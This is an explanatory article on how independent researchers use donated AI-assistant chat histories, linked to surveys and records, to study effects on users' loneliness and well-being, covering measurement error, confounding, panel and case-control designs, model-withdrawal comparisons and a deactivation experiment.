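# Donated chat histories linked to surveys and records: how independent researchers study what AI assistants do to their users

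## What data donation is and what it offers that company studies do not

Data donation is a research method in which people obtain a copy of the data a company holds about them and give it to researchers for a stated purpose. Social scientists developed it to study social media, search engines and phones. They now also use it to study AI assistants, the general-purpose chatbots that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer to the public (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini). In these studies, people donate a chat history, which contains the stored conversations of one account with their timestamps and other metadata.

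OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly active users at 700 million when it published a study of their conversations in 2025. Psychologists, economists and teachers would like to know whether using AI assistants changes how lonely people are, how well they learn or what they earn. The companies hold the conversations, but the evidence about loneliness, grades and pay is mostly in surveys, school records and government registers. To study these effects, researchers need both kinds of information about the same people.

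### One donor, from request to analysis

Imagine Marta belongs to a survey panel and uses ChatGPT most evenings. A university team wants to know whether people who ask an assistant for personal advice become lonelier. The team invites her to take part, and she fills in a questionnaire that includes a standard loneliness scale. She then asks OpenAI for her data and later receives an export file, which the research literature calls a data download package. She saves it on her laptop and opens it in the research team's program, which keeps only her messages and their dates. She looks through what remains, agrees to send it, and uploads it. She becomes a donor only when she uploads the data, so a panel member who ticked a box saying he would share his chats but never uploaded any counts as willing to donate, not as a donor.

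The steps follow a workflow that Boeschoten, Ausloos and colleagues (2020) designed with platforms such as Instagram in mind, in *A framework for digital trace data collection through data donation*. Researchers recruit respondents by ordinary survey sampling. Respondents request copies of their data and store them on their own devices, where software extracts the relevant variables. If respondents then consent, the extracted variables go to the researchers. Because respondents consent after the extraction, they can know what they are agreeing to send. Studies of AI assistants may have to depart from this workflow, since researchers often need to examine the wording of the messages.

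The team now uses a study code to join Marta's chat history to her questionnaire, a step called linkage. A classifier, today usually a language model following written instructions, sorts her messages into categories and labels 40 of the 400 as requests for personal advice. That 10% share is her exposure, the aspect of assistant use whose effect the team is studying. Three months later she answers the loneliness questions again, and her new score is the outcome. If the team also asks how often she seeks advice from ChatGPT and she answers "hardly ever", that answer is a self-report and may not match her chat history.

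Suppose Marta has become lonelier, and donors who used a larger share of their chats to seek advice also tended to have a larger rise in loneliness. ChatGPT may still not have caused any of the loneliness. Marta may have separated from her husband in the spring, which made her lonelier and also gave her more to ask advice about. The separation would then be a confounder, because it influences both the exposure (advice-seeking) and the outcome (loneliness) and so produces an association that is not an effect.

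### What companies learn from their own logs

A company can analyse its own logs, so it does not need to ask Marta for a file. In 2025, OpenAI's economic research team and the Harvard economist David Deming published a working paper that used 1.5 million conversations to describe what people use ChatGPT for. OpenAI has also linked usage to data on employment. At Google, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) sampled 15 million Gemini interactions for *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, and mapped both to one list of scientific tasks. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week.

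A later OpenAI study of scientists shows what log analysis can and cannot reveal. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic scientists. All were enrolled in a free plan that is to reach 100,000 researchers at selected institutions, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. After about a third of requests, the scientists asked the assistant to clarify, check or revise its output. According to OpenAI's web page for the report, 68% used ChatGPT to develop research ideas, and 98% of the scientists surveyed expect AI to speed up discovery in their field.

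The survey behind that last number had only 251 respondents, about 14% of the scientists whose messages OpenAI analysed, according to UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas*, which summarises coverage in *Nature*. Respondents estimated that without AI, research programming would take almost three times as long and generating ideas twice as long, though about 45% said they had to spend time checking or correcting answers. These are self-reports by people who had applied for free access to an AI product. A Chinese account of the same coverage, 许 (2026), *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who doubts the productivity gains because people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are worse. It also reports that OpenAI's team used only software to sort the messages, which protected the scientists'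 privacy but ruled out checking the labels by hand.

许 reports that Liao called it an open question how many AI-generated ideas end up in finished papers. ChatGPT's logs alone cannot show this, because papers are written, reviewed and published elsewhere. A team that recruited scientists directly could ask each for a chat history and a list of publications, and compare the two.

### The OpenAI and MIT studies of emotional use

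The main company-run work on well-being comes from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) report an analysis of conversations on the live service and a randomised controlled trial, which assigned participants at random to different conditions for using the chatbot. They looked at loneliness, how much people socialise, emotional dependence and problematic use.

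For the analysis of the live service, the researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, and formed two groups. Users joined the first group if they ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on any one day, and they stayed in it until the study ended. The second group was a random sample of people who used the voice mode. In mid-November 2024, both groups saw a pop-up on the ChatGPT website with 11 multiple-choice questions, mainly about whether they saw ChatGPT more as a tool or a companion. The researchers received 4,076 responses, 1,743 from the heavy users and 2,333 from the random sample, and linked each one to the respondent's internal user identifier, which was also attached to their conversations. Marta's questionnaire and chat history were linked in a similar way, except that here the company held both from the start.

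Separately from the survey, Phang and colleagues used automatic classifiers to look for signs of emotional involvement, such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name. They ran roughly 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations, without any person reading the conversations. They also tracked the usage of around 6,000 heavy voice users over three months.

The two groups gave similar survey answers. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and slightly more distressed by changes in its voice or personality, but only a minority in either group saw it as a friend. The classifiers found a clearer difference between the groups. Emotional cues were more common in heavy users' conversations, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of them. Very high use was associated with signs of dependence and lower perceived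 socialisation, but it is hard to tell which influences which because each person's answers come from a single moment. People also chose whether to answer, and the pop-up appeared only on the web, although voice mode had started out on phones, so it missed users who never opened the website.

The trial followed 981 participants for 28 days, and the researchers also analysed their 31,857 conversations, slightly more than one per person per day. The researchers varied both the model and the instructions for using it, and measured the four outcomes. Fang and colleagues describe the trial in full in a 2025 companion paper. Among people who used the chatbot for the same length of time, those with a voice model had better emotional well-being. Longer use and loneliness at the start were both associated with worse outcomes.

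The trial assigned models at random, so directly comparing the voice and text groups is a fair test of the model. But it did not randomise how long people talked, and lonely participants may have talked longer. If so, the link between long use and poor well-being has the same weakness as in the logs. The finding in favour of voice is also affected, because it holds duration constant, and duration may itself depend on whether someone was given a voice model.

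### Public collections and access under European law

Researchers without a partner inside a company have used public collections of chats. For WildChat, one of the best known, researchers offered free access to ChatGPT's models through their own website and asked users to agree to have their chats published. Anyone can download such a collection and test a classifier on it, which makes it useful for developing measures. It is of little help in studying how chatbots affect users. WildChat's users were told that their chats would be published, and few people would choose such a site for their most private questions. Nobody measured the users' loneliness or grades before or afterwards.

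European law has recently opened another route. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, places extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026 and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to meet these duties, which include assessing risks to users' physical and mental well-being (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

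The designation brings in Article 40 of the Act, which covers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that it gives researchers two kinds of access. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks in the EU or whether a company's measures against those risks are adequate. Article 40(12) also covers researchers who have not been vetted, but only for data that anyone can see on the service's interface. Marta's conversations are private, so Article 40(12) would not cover them.

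It is unsettled whether the EU law that gives vetted researchers access to platform data covers ChatGPT's chat function. OpenAI's figure of 159.1 million users in the EU, which Vermeulen and Lemoine cite, counts users of ChatGPT's search function, and much of what people do with ChatGPT involves no web search. The designation does not appear to treat the two functions separately. The two lawyers see a case for counting the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but they leave open whether the Commission will ever designate it in its own right. There is some precedent in the work of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that is using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites. A study of mental well-being could plausibly fit the law's list of risks, but a study of wages would be harder to fit.

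Boeschoten and colleagues point out that even when a company agrees to share data about its users, researchers generally cannot contact those users to ask for their consent. They therefore cannot give users a loneliness scale or ask permission to get their records from a school or hospital, so they have a record of use but no data on outcomes.

### What a company can do and what outsiders gain

OpenAI can give different people different versions of its model and observe the effects. Outside researchers can randomise who uses an assistant, or how, but they cannot change the model behind a participant's existing account. A company's logs also include people who would never volunteer for a study, and they cover enough users to study rare behaviour. If one user in a thousand shows some worrying pattern, a study with 500 donors would find half a case on average, while a company can find thousands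 of cases.

The first advantage independent researchers have is that they can choose which questions to ask and which outcomes to measure. A pop-up with 11 questions covers very little, and the company chooses the questions. A university team can give Marta a full clinical scale, repeat it over a year and, if she agrees, consult her medical records. It can ask her for exports from every assistant she uses, whereas each company sees only its own. It can also ask permission for a person to read some of her messages and check the classifier's labels against them, which OpenAI's study of scientists did not do.

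Donation also lets researchers publish findings without a company's approval. All three people who wrote the report on scientists work for OpenAI or are paid by it, and OpenAI employees were the primary authors on the study of emotional use. These ties don't prove bias, and Phang and colleagues did report the unflattering link between heavy use and dependence and put their classifier instructions online. But a company chooses which of its studies to release, and nobody outside it can rerun the analysis on the same conversations. Boeschoten and colleagues described this problem in earlier partnerships with social media firms, where the company could withdraw its cooperation at any time and researchers could not independently verify that the data were complete. Donation makes researchers less dependent on the company, but the company still produces the export.

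### Two kinds of error

Donated data have faults of their own. To list them systematically, Boeschoten and colleagues adapted the "total error" framework from survey research, which researchers use to identify what can go wrong at each step of a study. The framework covers errors in what the data record (measurement) and in who is included (representation).

Measurement starts with the construct, what the researchers want to measure. In Marta's study, this might be reliance on an assistant for emotional support. The researchers cannot observe that directly, so they choose an indicator, here the share of messages that ask for personal advice. The indicator may not match the construct, since someone who asks "What should I say to my sister?" may want emotional support or just help with a birthday message. Boeschoten and colleagues give the example of adolescents' Instagram photos, which may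 show how they want others to see them more than how they feel. They consider such a mismatch the most serious kind of measurement error because it occurs at the first step and can undermine everything that follows. They advise measuring the same construct in more than one way, so they place the donation inside a larger survey.

The next source of error is what the company records. Instagram's export logs a location only when the user attaches one to a post, so it is a poor guide to whether a teenager is at home. Similarly, Marta's export may not include a conversation that she deleted or held on her sister's account. The extraction program can then misread the file, and the classifier can put a message in the wrong category.

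To get a representative sample, researchers define a population, such as adults who use AI assistants, then find a list to sample from and send invitations. Ordinary surveys also lose people at these steps, but donation adds more points at which people can drop out, since each person must request an export, wait for it, open it and agree to send it. If those who confide most in ChatGPT are also the least willing to upload their chats, the donors will show less emotional use than the population does. Recruiting more donors in the same way would make the estimate more precise without correcting this bias.

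Reducing one kind of error can increase the other. If the team asks Marta and the other participants for the full text of their messages, it can check its classifier properly, but some people will refuse. If the software on her laptop sends only a count of advice requests, more people may take part, but the team has to rely on labels it cannot check. Readers need both the classifier's accuracy and the response rate to judge a study.

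The framework of Boeschoten and colleagues ends with the finished dataset and does not cover modelling or inference, so it leaves out confounding. A team could measure Marta's advice-seeking without error, in a perfectly representative sample, and still mistake the effect of her separation for an effect of ChatGPT.

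## Choosing a comparison that can show an effect

Suppose that among 500 donors, the heaviest users of ChatGPT score 0.4 points higher on a loneliness scale than the lightest users. To call that difference an effect, the researchers need to know how lonely the heavy users would have been if they had used ChatGPT less. Nobody can observe this, so they estimate it from other people, or from the same people at another time. If they choose a poor comparison, adding donors or using a more accurate classifier will not correct the estimate.

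### Why heavy users may be lonelier anyway

Marta's separation is a confounder that arose during the study, but others are present throughout. People who work nights or care for a sick parent may see few friends and also spend long hours alone with a phone. They would be lonely heavy users even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone.

Loneliness can also cause ChatGPT use, as when someone opens it because they have nobody to call in the evening. Researchers call this reverse causation. In a single survey, it produces the same correlation as an effect of ChatGPT use on loneliness.

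Studies that follow people over time face a further problem, because AI use and the outcome being studied may both be changing for everyone. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) analysed the chat histories of 300 donors. The share who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a given month rose from around 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. If the donors had also grown lonelier over that year, perhaps because more of them worked from home, companion use and loneliness would have risen together without either affecting the other.

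Random assignment deals with all of these objections, but only for what the researchers assign. Researchers in the OpenAI and MIT trial assigned participants to text or voice and to a type of conversation. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant effects of these conditions. Longer use was associated with worse outcomes, but participants chose how long to use the chatbot, so every objection above applies to that association.

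### Surveying people once

A cross-sectional study measures use and outcome at a single time. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou for *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*. They related respondents' use of AI for companionship to their scores on a three-item loneliness scale, adjusting for demographic, household, health and digital circumstances. Adjustment in effect compares people who are alike in those respects, such as two women of the same age and health who both live alone.

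Statistical adjustment removes only the confounders that the researchers thought to ask about and measured well, and it does not rule out reverse causation. It can also remove part of the effect being studied. For example, if chatting leaves less time for friends, and that makes people lonelier, then adjusting for time with friends hides some of the loneliness that chatting causes.

The first Character.AI donation study was also a cross-section. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that it linked emotional support from AI companions to lower well-being among users with small social networks. Because donated messages are dated, the team can measure use over the six months before the survey, but this improves a cross-section only modestly. Loneliness tends to last, so a person who is lonely today was probably already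 lonely when those messages were written. A cross-section can reliably show which users are lonely and what they use an assistant for, but it gives only weak evidence about why.

### Surveying the same people again

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to chatbots with invented personas. They recruited the users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. The surveys covered how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how comfortable they felt disclosing personal matters. They measured well-being with six questions, including one on loneliness.

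All the measures of use came from questionnaires, including an estimate of minutes per day, and the longitudinal models included no chat logs. The only text the researchers classified was a few keywords in which participants described their relationship with the characters. The researchers set use to zero for the 108 people who had stopped using the chatbots by the second survey.

Their main model predicts well-being at follow-up from well-being at the start, use at the start and use at follow-up. It also adjusts for age, gender, relationship status and time on the platform, all measured at the start. The results are in standard deviations, a unit that puts different scales on a common footing:

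- People who used the chatbots one standard deviation more intensively at the start were 0.42 higher on intensity a year later.
- People one standard deviation higher on intensity at follow-up had well-being 0.08 lower than the rest of the model would predict.
- Multiplying the two gives −0.03, which the researchers interpret as the part of the association that runs through sustained use.
- Intensity at the start had no clear link of its own with later well-being (−0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.06).

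The −0.08 is the weak point, because use and well-being at follow-up come from the same questionnaire. Adjusting for well-being at the start helps, since it rules out the simplest alternative, that unhappy people were heavy users from the beginning and stayed that way. But a person whose life went wrong in month five may have turned to the chatbot in month six, and the model would attribute the lower well-being to the chatbot. The model would not account for Marta's separation either, because it includes her relationship status only at the start. The lack of an association with early use doesn't show that chatbots are harmless, because the model holds later use fixed, and early use may do harm by leading to later use.

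Zhang and colleagues tried to address the timing problem by simulating use between the surveys. They mixed each person's first and second measurements in varying proportions, added random noise, and ran the models again. The association with well-being stayed negative but weakened as the mix moved towards the first measurement. We would expect this pattern if recent use matters most, but also if low well-being drives use. Dated messages would provide information about what happened between the surveys, which a mixture of the two measurements cannot, and the researchers recommend continuous logging for future work.

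The paper also argues that chatbots displace human company. In the second survey, heavier users spent less time with other people in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (0.14). But the researchers asked about time in person only in that survey, so they can't tell whether heavier users had cut back on time with others or had always spent less.

#### Person and period effects

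With two or more surveys, a team can compare each person with herself. The standard model is

Y_it = a_i + d_t + b·X_it + e_it

where i stands for a person and t for a survey round. Y_it is that person's loneliness in that round and X_it is the exposure, for instance messages per day over the preceding month.

The person effect a_i covers everything about someone that stays the same throughout the study, measured or not, such as temperament, childhood or a long-standing illness. The period effect d_t covers anything that changes everyone's loneliness equally in a given round, such as winter. The coefficient b is the change in loneliness associated with one more message a day. The error term e_it covers everything else, including events that affect one person at one time and mistakes in answering the questions.

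Suppose Marta goes from 5 messages a day to 15 while her loneliness rises from 2.0 to 2.3. Another panel member, Jonas, stays at 5 messages a day while his loneliness rises from 2.6 to 2.7. Jonas is lonelier than Marta in both rounds, but this doesn't affect the estimate of b, which uses only changes. Because his use stayed the same, his rise of 0.1 estimates the period effect. Marta's loneliness rose by 0.2 more than his, and her use rose by 10 messages a day, so b is 0.02 for each additional daily message.

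Economists also use the same two terms well beyond surveys. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a study of a healthcare chatbot experiment, includes an effect for each physician, which absorbs fixed differences between physicians, and one for each week, which absorbs shocks common to all of them. Its standard errors also account for correlation between the same physician's results in different weeks. A donor study needs to account for the same correlation within each donor's results, or it will overstate how much independent evidence it has.

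Marta's separation is still in the error term. It happened between the two rounds and raised both her loneliness and her use, so the added loneliness shows up in the model as an effect of ChatGPT. The team can ask about breakups and add them to the model, but it has to think of each such event in advance. Reverse causation within a round is also still a problem, as is reverse causation across rounds, because the usual estimate assumes that loneliness in one round has no influence on use in a later one. If lonely people respond by chatting more, b will be biased, most of all in studies with few rounds.

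The model also depends heavily on accurate measures of change. People whose use stays constant, like Jonas, help to estimate the period effect, but b can be estimated only if other people's use changes. If half of the apparent changes come from people who tick "31–60 minutes" in one survey and "1–2 hours" in the next when their habits haven't changed, the estimate of b will shrink towards zero. Counts from a chat history have an advantage here because they don't depend on people's estimates of their own use.

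#### Does loneliness come before the chatbot or after?

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tested whether social chatbot use predicted loneliness and whether loneliness predicted social chatbot use in a year-long study published in *Psychological Science*. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes the design. The study sent four surveys, four months apart, to 2,149 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia, and 979 completed all four. Each survey asked how often participants had used chatbots socially over the past four months, counting requests for advice on life decisions as social use. Between 26% and 30% reported such use in any one survey.

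People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. Increased use in turn predicted more isolation at the following survey. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the mixed result by saying that social connection is a more stable trait, so a few months of chatting would probably not change it, whereas feelings of isolation come and go. That is plausible, but the worrying half of the result comes from a single question. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

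The path from loneliness to use appeared with both measures. Reverse causation is therefore a real possibility in every cross-sectional study of this subject, and the assumption behind the usual person-effects estimate may well fail. The study also recorded major life events, which bears on Marta's case. Hedrih reports that a breakup tended to be followed by weaker social connection but not by more chatbot use. To be a confounder, a breakup would have to increase both loneliness and chatbot use. However, the sample may include too few breakups to settle the matter, and an average can hide people like Marta.

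Four surveys establish the order of events better than two, but they still can't rule out a confounder that changes over time. For example, gradually worsening depression could make people feel lonely first and withdraw to a chatbot later. Participants also report both their chatbot use and their loneliness themselves, so a month of low mood may affect their answers about both.

### Starting from an event or a diagnosis

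Some outcomes are too rare to study with a panel. If 1% of users start treatment for depression in a given year, a panel of 500 donors will include about five of them. A case-control study starts with people who have had the outcome and comparable people who have not, then looks back at what each group did beforehand. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) points out that donation suits this design because researchers can recover past behaviour over the same period for both groups. Researchers identify the outcome by a clinical or survey criterion, so they don't have to infer it from the chats.

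Suppose a team recruits 100 users who began treatment (cases) and 100 who did not (controls). It reads each case's chats from the six months before treatment, and a matched control's chats from the same calendar months, because ChatGPT and the way people used it were changing. Frequent requests for emotional support appear in the chats of 40 cases and 25 controls. The odds are 40 to 60 among cases and 25 to 75 among controls, so the odds ratio is 2. In an ordinary case-control study, patients may remember more than healthy people do because they have searched their memories for a cause. The chats avoid this problem because they were recorded before the diagnosis.

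An odds ratio of 2 still doesn't establish an effect. Depression usually begins well before treatment, and its early symptoms may have driven people to seek support. The team can check whether the groups already differed 12 to 18 months before treatment. If the difference appears only in the last few weeks, early illness is the likelier explanation. Stable confounders also remain, so a good case-control study is not necessarily stronger than a good panel study, but it makes it possible to study outcomes too rare for a panel.

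An event-centred design lines up each person's chats around a dated event, such as an exam, a redundancy or a bereavement. If requests for advice made up 3% of Marta's messages in the eight weeks before her separation and 14% in the eight weeks after, the team has learned that the separation changed her use, but not how that use affected her. To learn that, the team needs an event that changes the assistant without changing anything else in her life.

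Model updates and releases come close to providing a comparison that can show an effect. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) uses the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 to study r/MyBoyfriendisAI, a Reddit community about AI companions. In an interrupted time series analysis, the researchers measured the sentiment and topics of each day's posts, then estimated whether each measure jumped at the release and whether its trend changed afterwards. Because there is no second community for comparison, the analysis can't separate the effects of GPT-5 from those of other news that week.

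The mix of people posting may also have changed, since users who are upset about a release have more reason to write. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) has the same limitation because it compares reviews of Character.AI across versions of the app without following individual users. If ratings fall after an update, the same people may like the app less, or different people may be writing the reviews. A donated history covers one account before and after the change, which removes that ambiguity.

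### Measuring the effect of one model

ChatGPT is a series of models under one name, and people may react to them differently. The exports that Karnam and colleagues collected record each message's creation time and the model used, so researchers can study how people react to a particular model.

Karnam and colleagues compared conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Under the newer model, the share of conversations about health was 33% higher, the share about mental health was 19% higher, and the share about programming was 52% lower. The share in which donors followed the assistant's suggestions for continuing at least once rose from about 11% to almost 50%. GPT-4o may not explain all of these changes, because the comparison is also between earlier and later years, and over that time people grew used to chatbots and heard from friends what else they could do with them. Everyone switched models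 at roughly the same time, so there is no group to show what would have happened without the change.

A withdrawal can supply one, if only some people depended on the model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. A team could identify donors who had relied on it, for example those who had used it for at least half of their messages the previous autumn, and compare them with other users before and after. This is a difference-in-differences design. With invented scores on a loneliness scale, it might look like this:

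| | Before withdrawal | After withdrawal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant users | 2.4 | 2.6 | +0.2 |
| Other users | 2.1 | 2.2 | +0.1 |
| Gap between groups | 0.3 | 0.4 | +0.1 |

Comparing the groups only after the withdrawal would give an effect of 0.4, but 0.3 of that difference was there before. Following only the reliant users would give 0.2, but other users became lonelier too. The design assumes that without the withdrawal, reliant users would have risen by 0.1, as the others did, to 2.5. They reached 2.6, so the estimated effect is 0.1. In the earlier equation, X_it would be 1 for reliant users after the withdrawal and 0 otherwise, and b would be 0.1.

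Chance alone could produce a difference that small. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.7 and each group has 250 people, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.02 to 0.22. The team would need roughly 770 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.1. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on any given day, so a random sample of 1,000 users would contain about one of them. The team would therefore have to recruit reliant users deliberately.

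#### What would break the example

The estimate depends on the assumption that the two groups' scores would have moved in parallel without the withdrawal. Suppose an earlier survey had put reliant users at 2.2 and the others at 2.0. Then the gap was already widening by 0.1 between surveys before OpenAI withdrew anything, and the estimated effect disappears. A team with only one survey from before the withdrawal can't make this check. Parallel movement in the past doesn't guarantee it in the future, but a study that hasn't checked for it doesn't deserve much trust.

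The February withdrawal of GPT-4o allows only an imperfect before-and-after comparison. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), OpenAI had already withdrawn the model in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after protests. People who still relied on it in February had therefore paid to keep it and had already lost it once. OpenAI announced the final withdrawal on 29 January, so a "before" survey in early February would include people who were already upset, and the study would underestimate the effect of the withdrawal.

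Paying subscribers who used GPT-4o are most naturally compared with other paying subscribers, since free users had lost the model months earlier. But GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were removed from ChatGPT on the same day, so the comparison group could include people who had also lost a model they depended on. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* also explains that the retired models stayed available through the API, the service that developers use to build on them. A determined user could keep using a retired model outside ChatGPT, and her ChatGPT export would show only that she had stopped.

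The record of which models a person used can also mislead. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) quotes a post saying that ChatGPT may switch mid-conversation to a reasoning model or GPT-5 when the topic becomes sensitive and emotional. The model a person picked may then differ from the one that answered. If the export records the one that answered, a man who chose GPT-4o every night to talk about his grief could appear to have barely used it, and the team would wrongly put him in the comparison group.

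Dropout can distort the comparison in a similar way. If the unhappiest of the users who rely on the assistant cancel their subscriptions and stop answering surveys, those who remain will seem to have coped well.

#### What a withdrawal can tell us

Even a flawless version of this study would estimate the effect of taking GPT-4o away from people who relied on it, not the effect of having used it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes users who had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their working routines around it, and who experienced its removal as a collapse. If loneliness rose after the withdrawal, that might mean the model had been making people less lonely. It might also reflect distress at losing something familiar, which would fade within weeks, so the team should survey people again some months later.

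Taking away one model is also different from taking away assistants altogether. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which taking away assistants altogether reduced loneliness. The reliant users in the example still had ChatGPT, but with a different model.

### Chat histories reach back further than surveys

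A team that recruits donors in the autumn of 2026 can obtain their chats from before GPT-4o was withdrawn, which can show who relied on which model and how their use was changing. But unless somebody measured the donors' loneliness at that time, the team will have no baseline for it. The donors in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, for example, had been active for an average of 714 days but answered the researchers' survey only after donating.

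The best remedy is to recruit from a panel that has asked its members about loneliness for years. Outcomes that leave dated records, such as grades, prescriptions or earnings, can also show how people were doing earlier. Asking people now how lonely they were last winter is a poor substitute, since people who feel bad today may remember the past as worse than it was.

A team without such records can prepare for the next change. OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models on 11 March 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o, so a team that starts surveying a panel now may not have to wait long. It should survey the panel at regular intervals, because a company may give only two weeks' notice. It should also use only chats from before the announcement to decide which users count as reliant, so that people's reactions to the change can't affect which group they are in.

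A classifier that estimates past loneliness from the chats themselves could mislead researchers, because people choose what to tell an assistant, and that choice depends partly on how it talks to them. Karnam and colleagues found that ChatGPT's use of human-like language, such as expressions of feeling, rose from 30% to around 60% after mid-2024. If a warmer model leads people to send more sad messages when they are no sadder than before, a classifier would record them as having become lonelier on the day the model changed.

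## Running a randomised experiment without the company

A team that cannot wait for a company to withdraw a model can create its own comparison by assigning people at random. It can pay regular users to stop, give participants a chatbot that the team runs itself, or ask a random half of a panel to use an assistant more. These designs estimate different effects, but in all of them the team can use participants' chat histories to see what they did before, during and after the experiment.

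### Paying users to stop

From May to July 2026, Zhao and colleagues ran a deactivation experiment that took assistants away from people who already used them. Lead author Dora Zhao, quoted in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026), explains that many earlier trials had studied what happens when people start using AI, but assistants were already common by then, so the team wanted to study sustained use.

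The researchers screened 7,900 ChatGPT users in the United States through Prolific. To qualify, people had to use ChatGPT as their main assistant for at least 15 minutes a day, have used it for at least a month, and browse mainly in Chrome. They also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The team invited 1,250 people who met the criteria, and 625 entered the experiment, about 8% of those screened.

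The researchers grouped participants by how intensively and for how long they had used ChatGPT, then randomly assigned people within each group to go without assistants for 14 days (306 people) or one day (319 people). They gave the control group a one-day break, rather than none, to make the study's purpose harder to guess and keep dropout rates similar between the two conditions. People who kept to the break earned a bonus of $80 for two weeks or $5.71 for one day, and everyone could earn up to $22.25 for answering surveys. If everyone had complied and finished, the payments would have totalled about $40,000. An OpenAI grant supported the payments, though the researchers state that OpenAI had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish.

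Participants installed a Chrome extension that blocked 36 web addresses of AI assistants and every page under them. The extension also checked the list of recent conversations in each participant's ChatGPT account, which covers all of a person's devices, so it could detect messages sent from a phone. Because this check would miss other assistants used on a phone, such as Gemini, the team also asked participants whether they had used any assistant.

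### Less loneliness, but no clear gain in well-being

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (b = −0.10, p = 0.03). The two-week group also reported more frequent in-person contact (0.18) and more social support (0.10). The break from AI had no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological well-being.

Most participants used ChatGPT for productivity rather than company. Some 84% said productivity was their most frequent use, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the team collected. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people take small requests to assistants that they would otherwise make of each other. When people in the two-week group wrote about how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers mentioned turning to others for help or contact they would have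 sought from AI, but 42% described little or no change.

The effect is also small for a study of this size. Dolan notes that the team had planned for a difference of at least 0.30. A small estimate that only just reaches significance in a study designed to find large effects is more likely to be too high than too low, because a lower one would have been reported as no effect. The researchers also changed their main analysis from a comparison of the first and last surveys to one that used every survey round, though they report that a check closer to the original plan gave similar results. A bigger concern is that participants knew how long they had to abstain and rated their own loneliness, so those who had just earned $80 for living without AI may have felt that they ought to have benefited.

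People who had used ChatGPT for longer showed a larger fall in loneliness, while daily time on it made no difference. Participants had estimated both figures themselves, so a team that collected donated chat histories at the start of an experiment could repeat the comparison using message counts.

### The effect on people who kept to the break

The −0.10 estimate is an intention-to-treat effect, which compares people by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they did as asked. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a randomised study of students, points out that this kind of effect may be what an institution needs to know, since it can permit students to use AI but cannot force them to. Similarly, the Stanford estimate is the effect of offering people money to stop.

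To estimate the effect of actually stopping, researchers need to allow for people who did not. Among those who completed the final survey, 81% of the two-week group (214 of 263) and 92% of the one-day group (217 of 237) kept to their assigned break. The people of interest here are compliers: those who would abstain for two weeks if assigned to do so, but not otherwise. The standard estimate divides the difference in outcomes by the difference in behaviour:

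effect on compliers = difference in loneliness ÷ difference in the share who abstained for two weeks

If nobody in the control group went without AI for two weeks, the difference in behaviour is 0.81 − 0 and the effect on compliers is about −0.10 ÷ 0.81 = −0.12. This calculation excludes the 92% because that figure describes people who abstained for one day.

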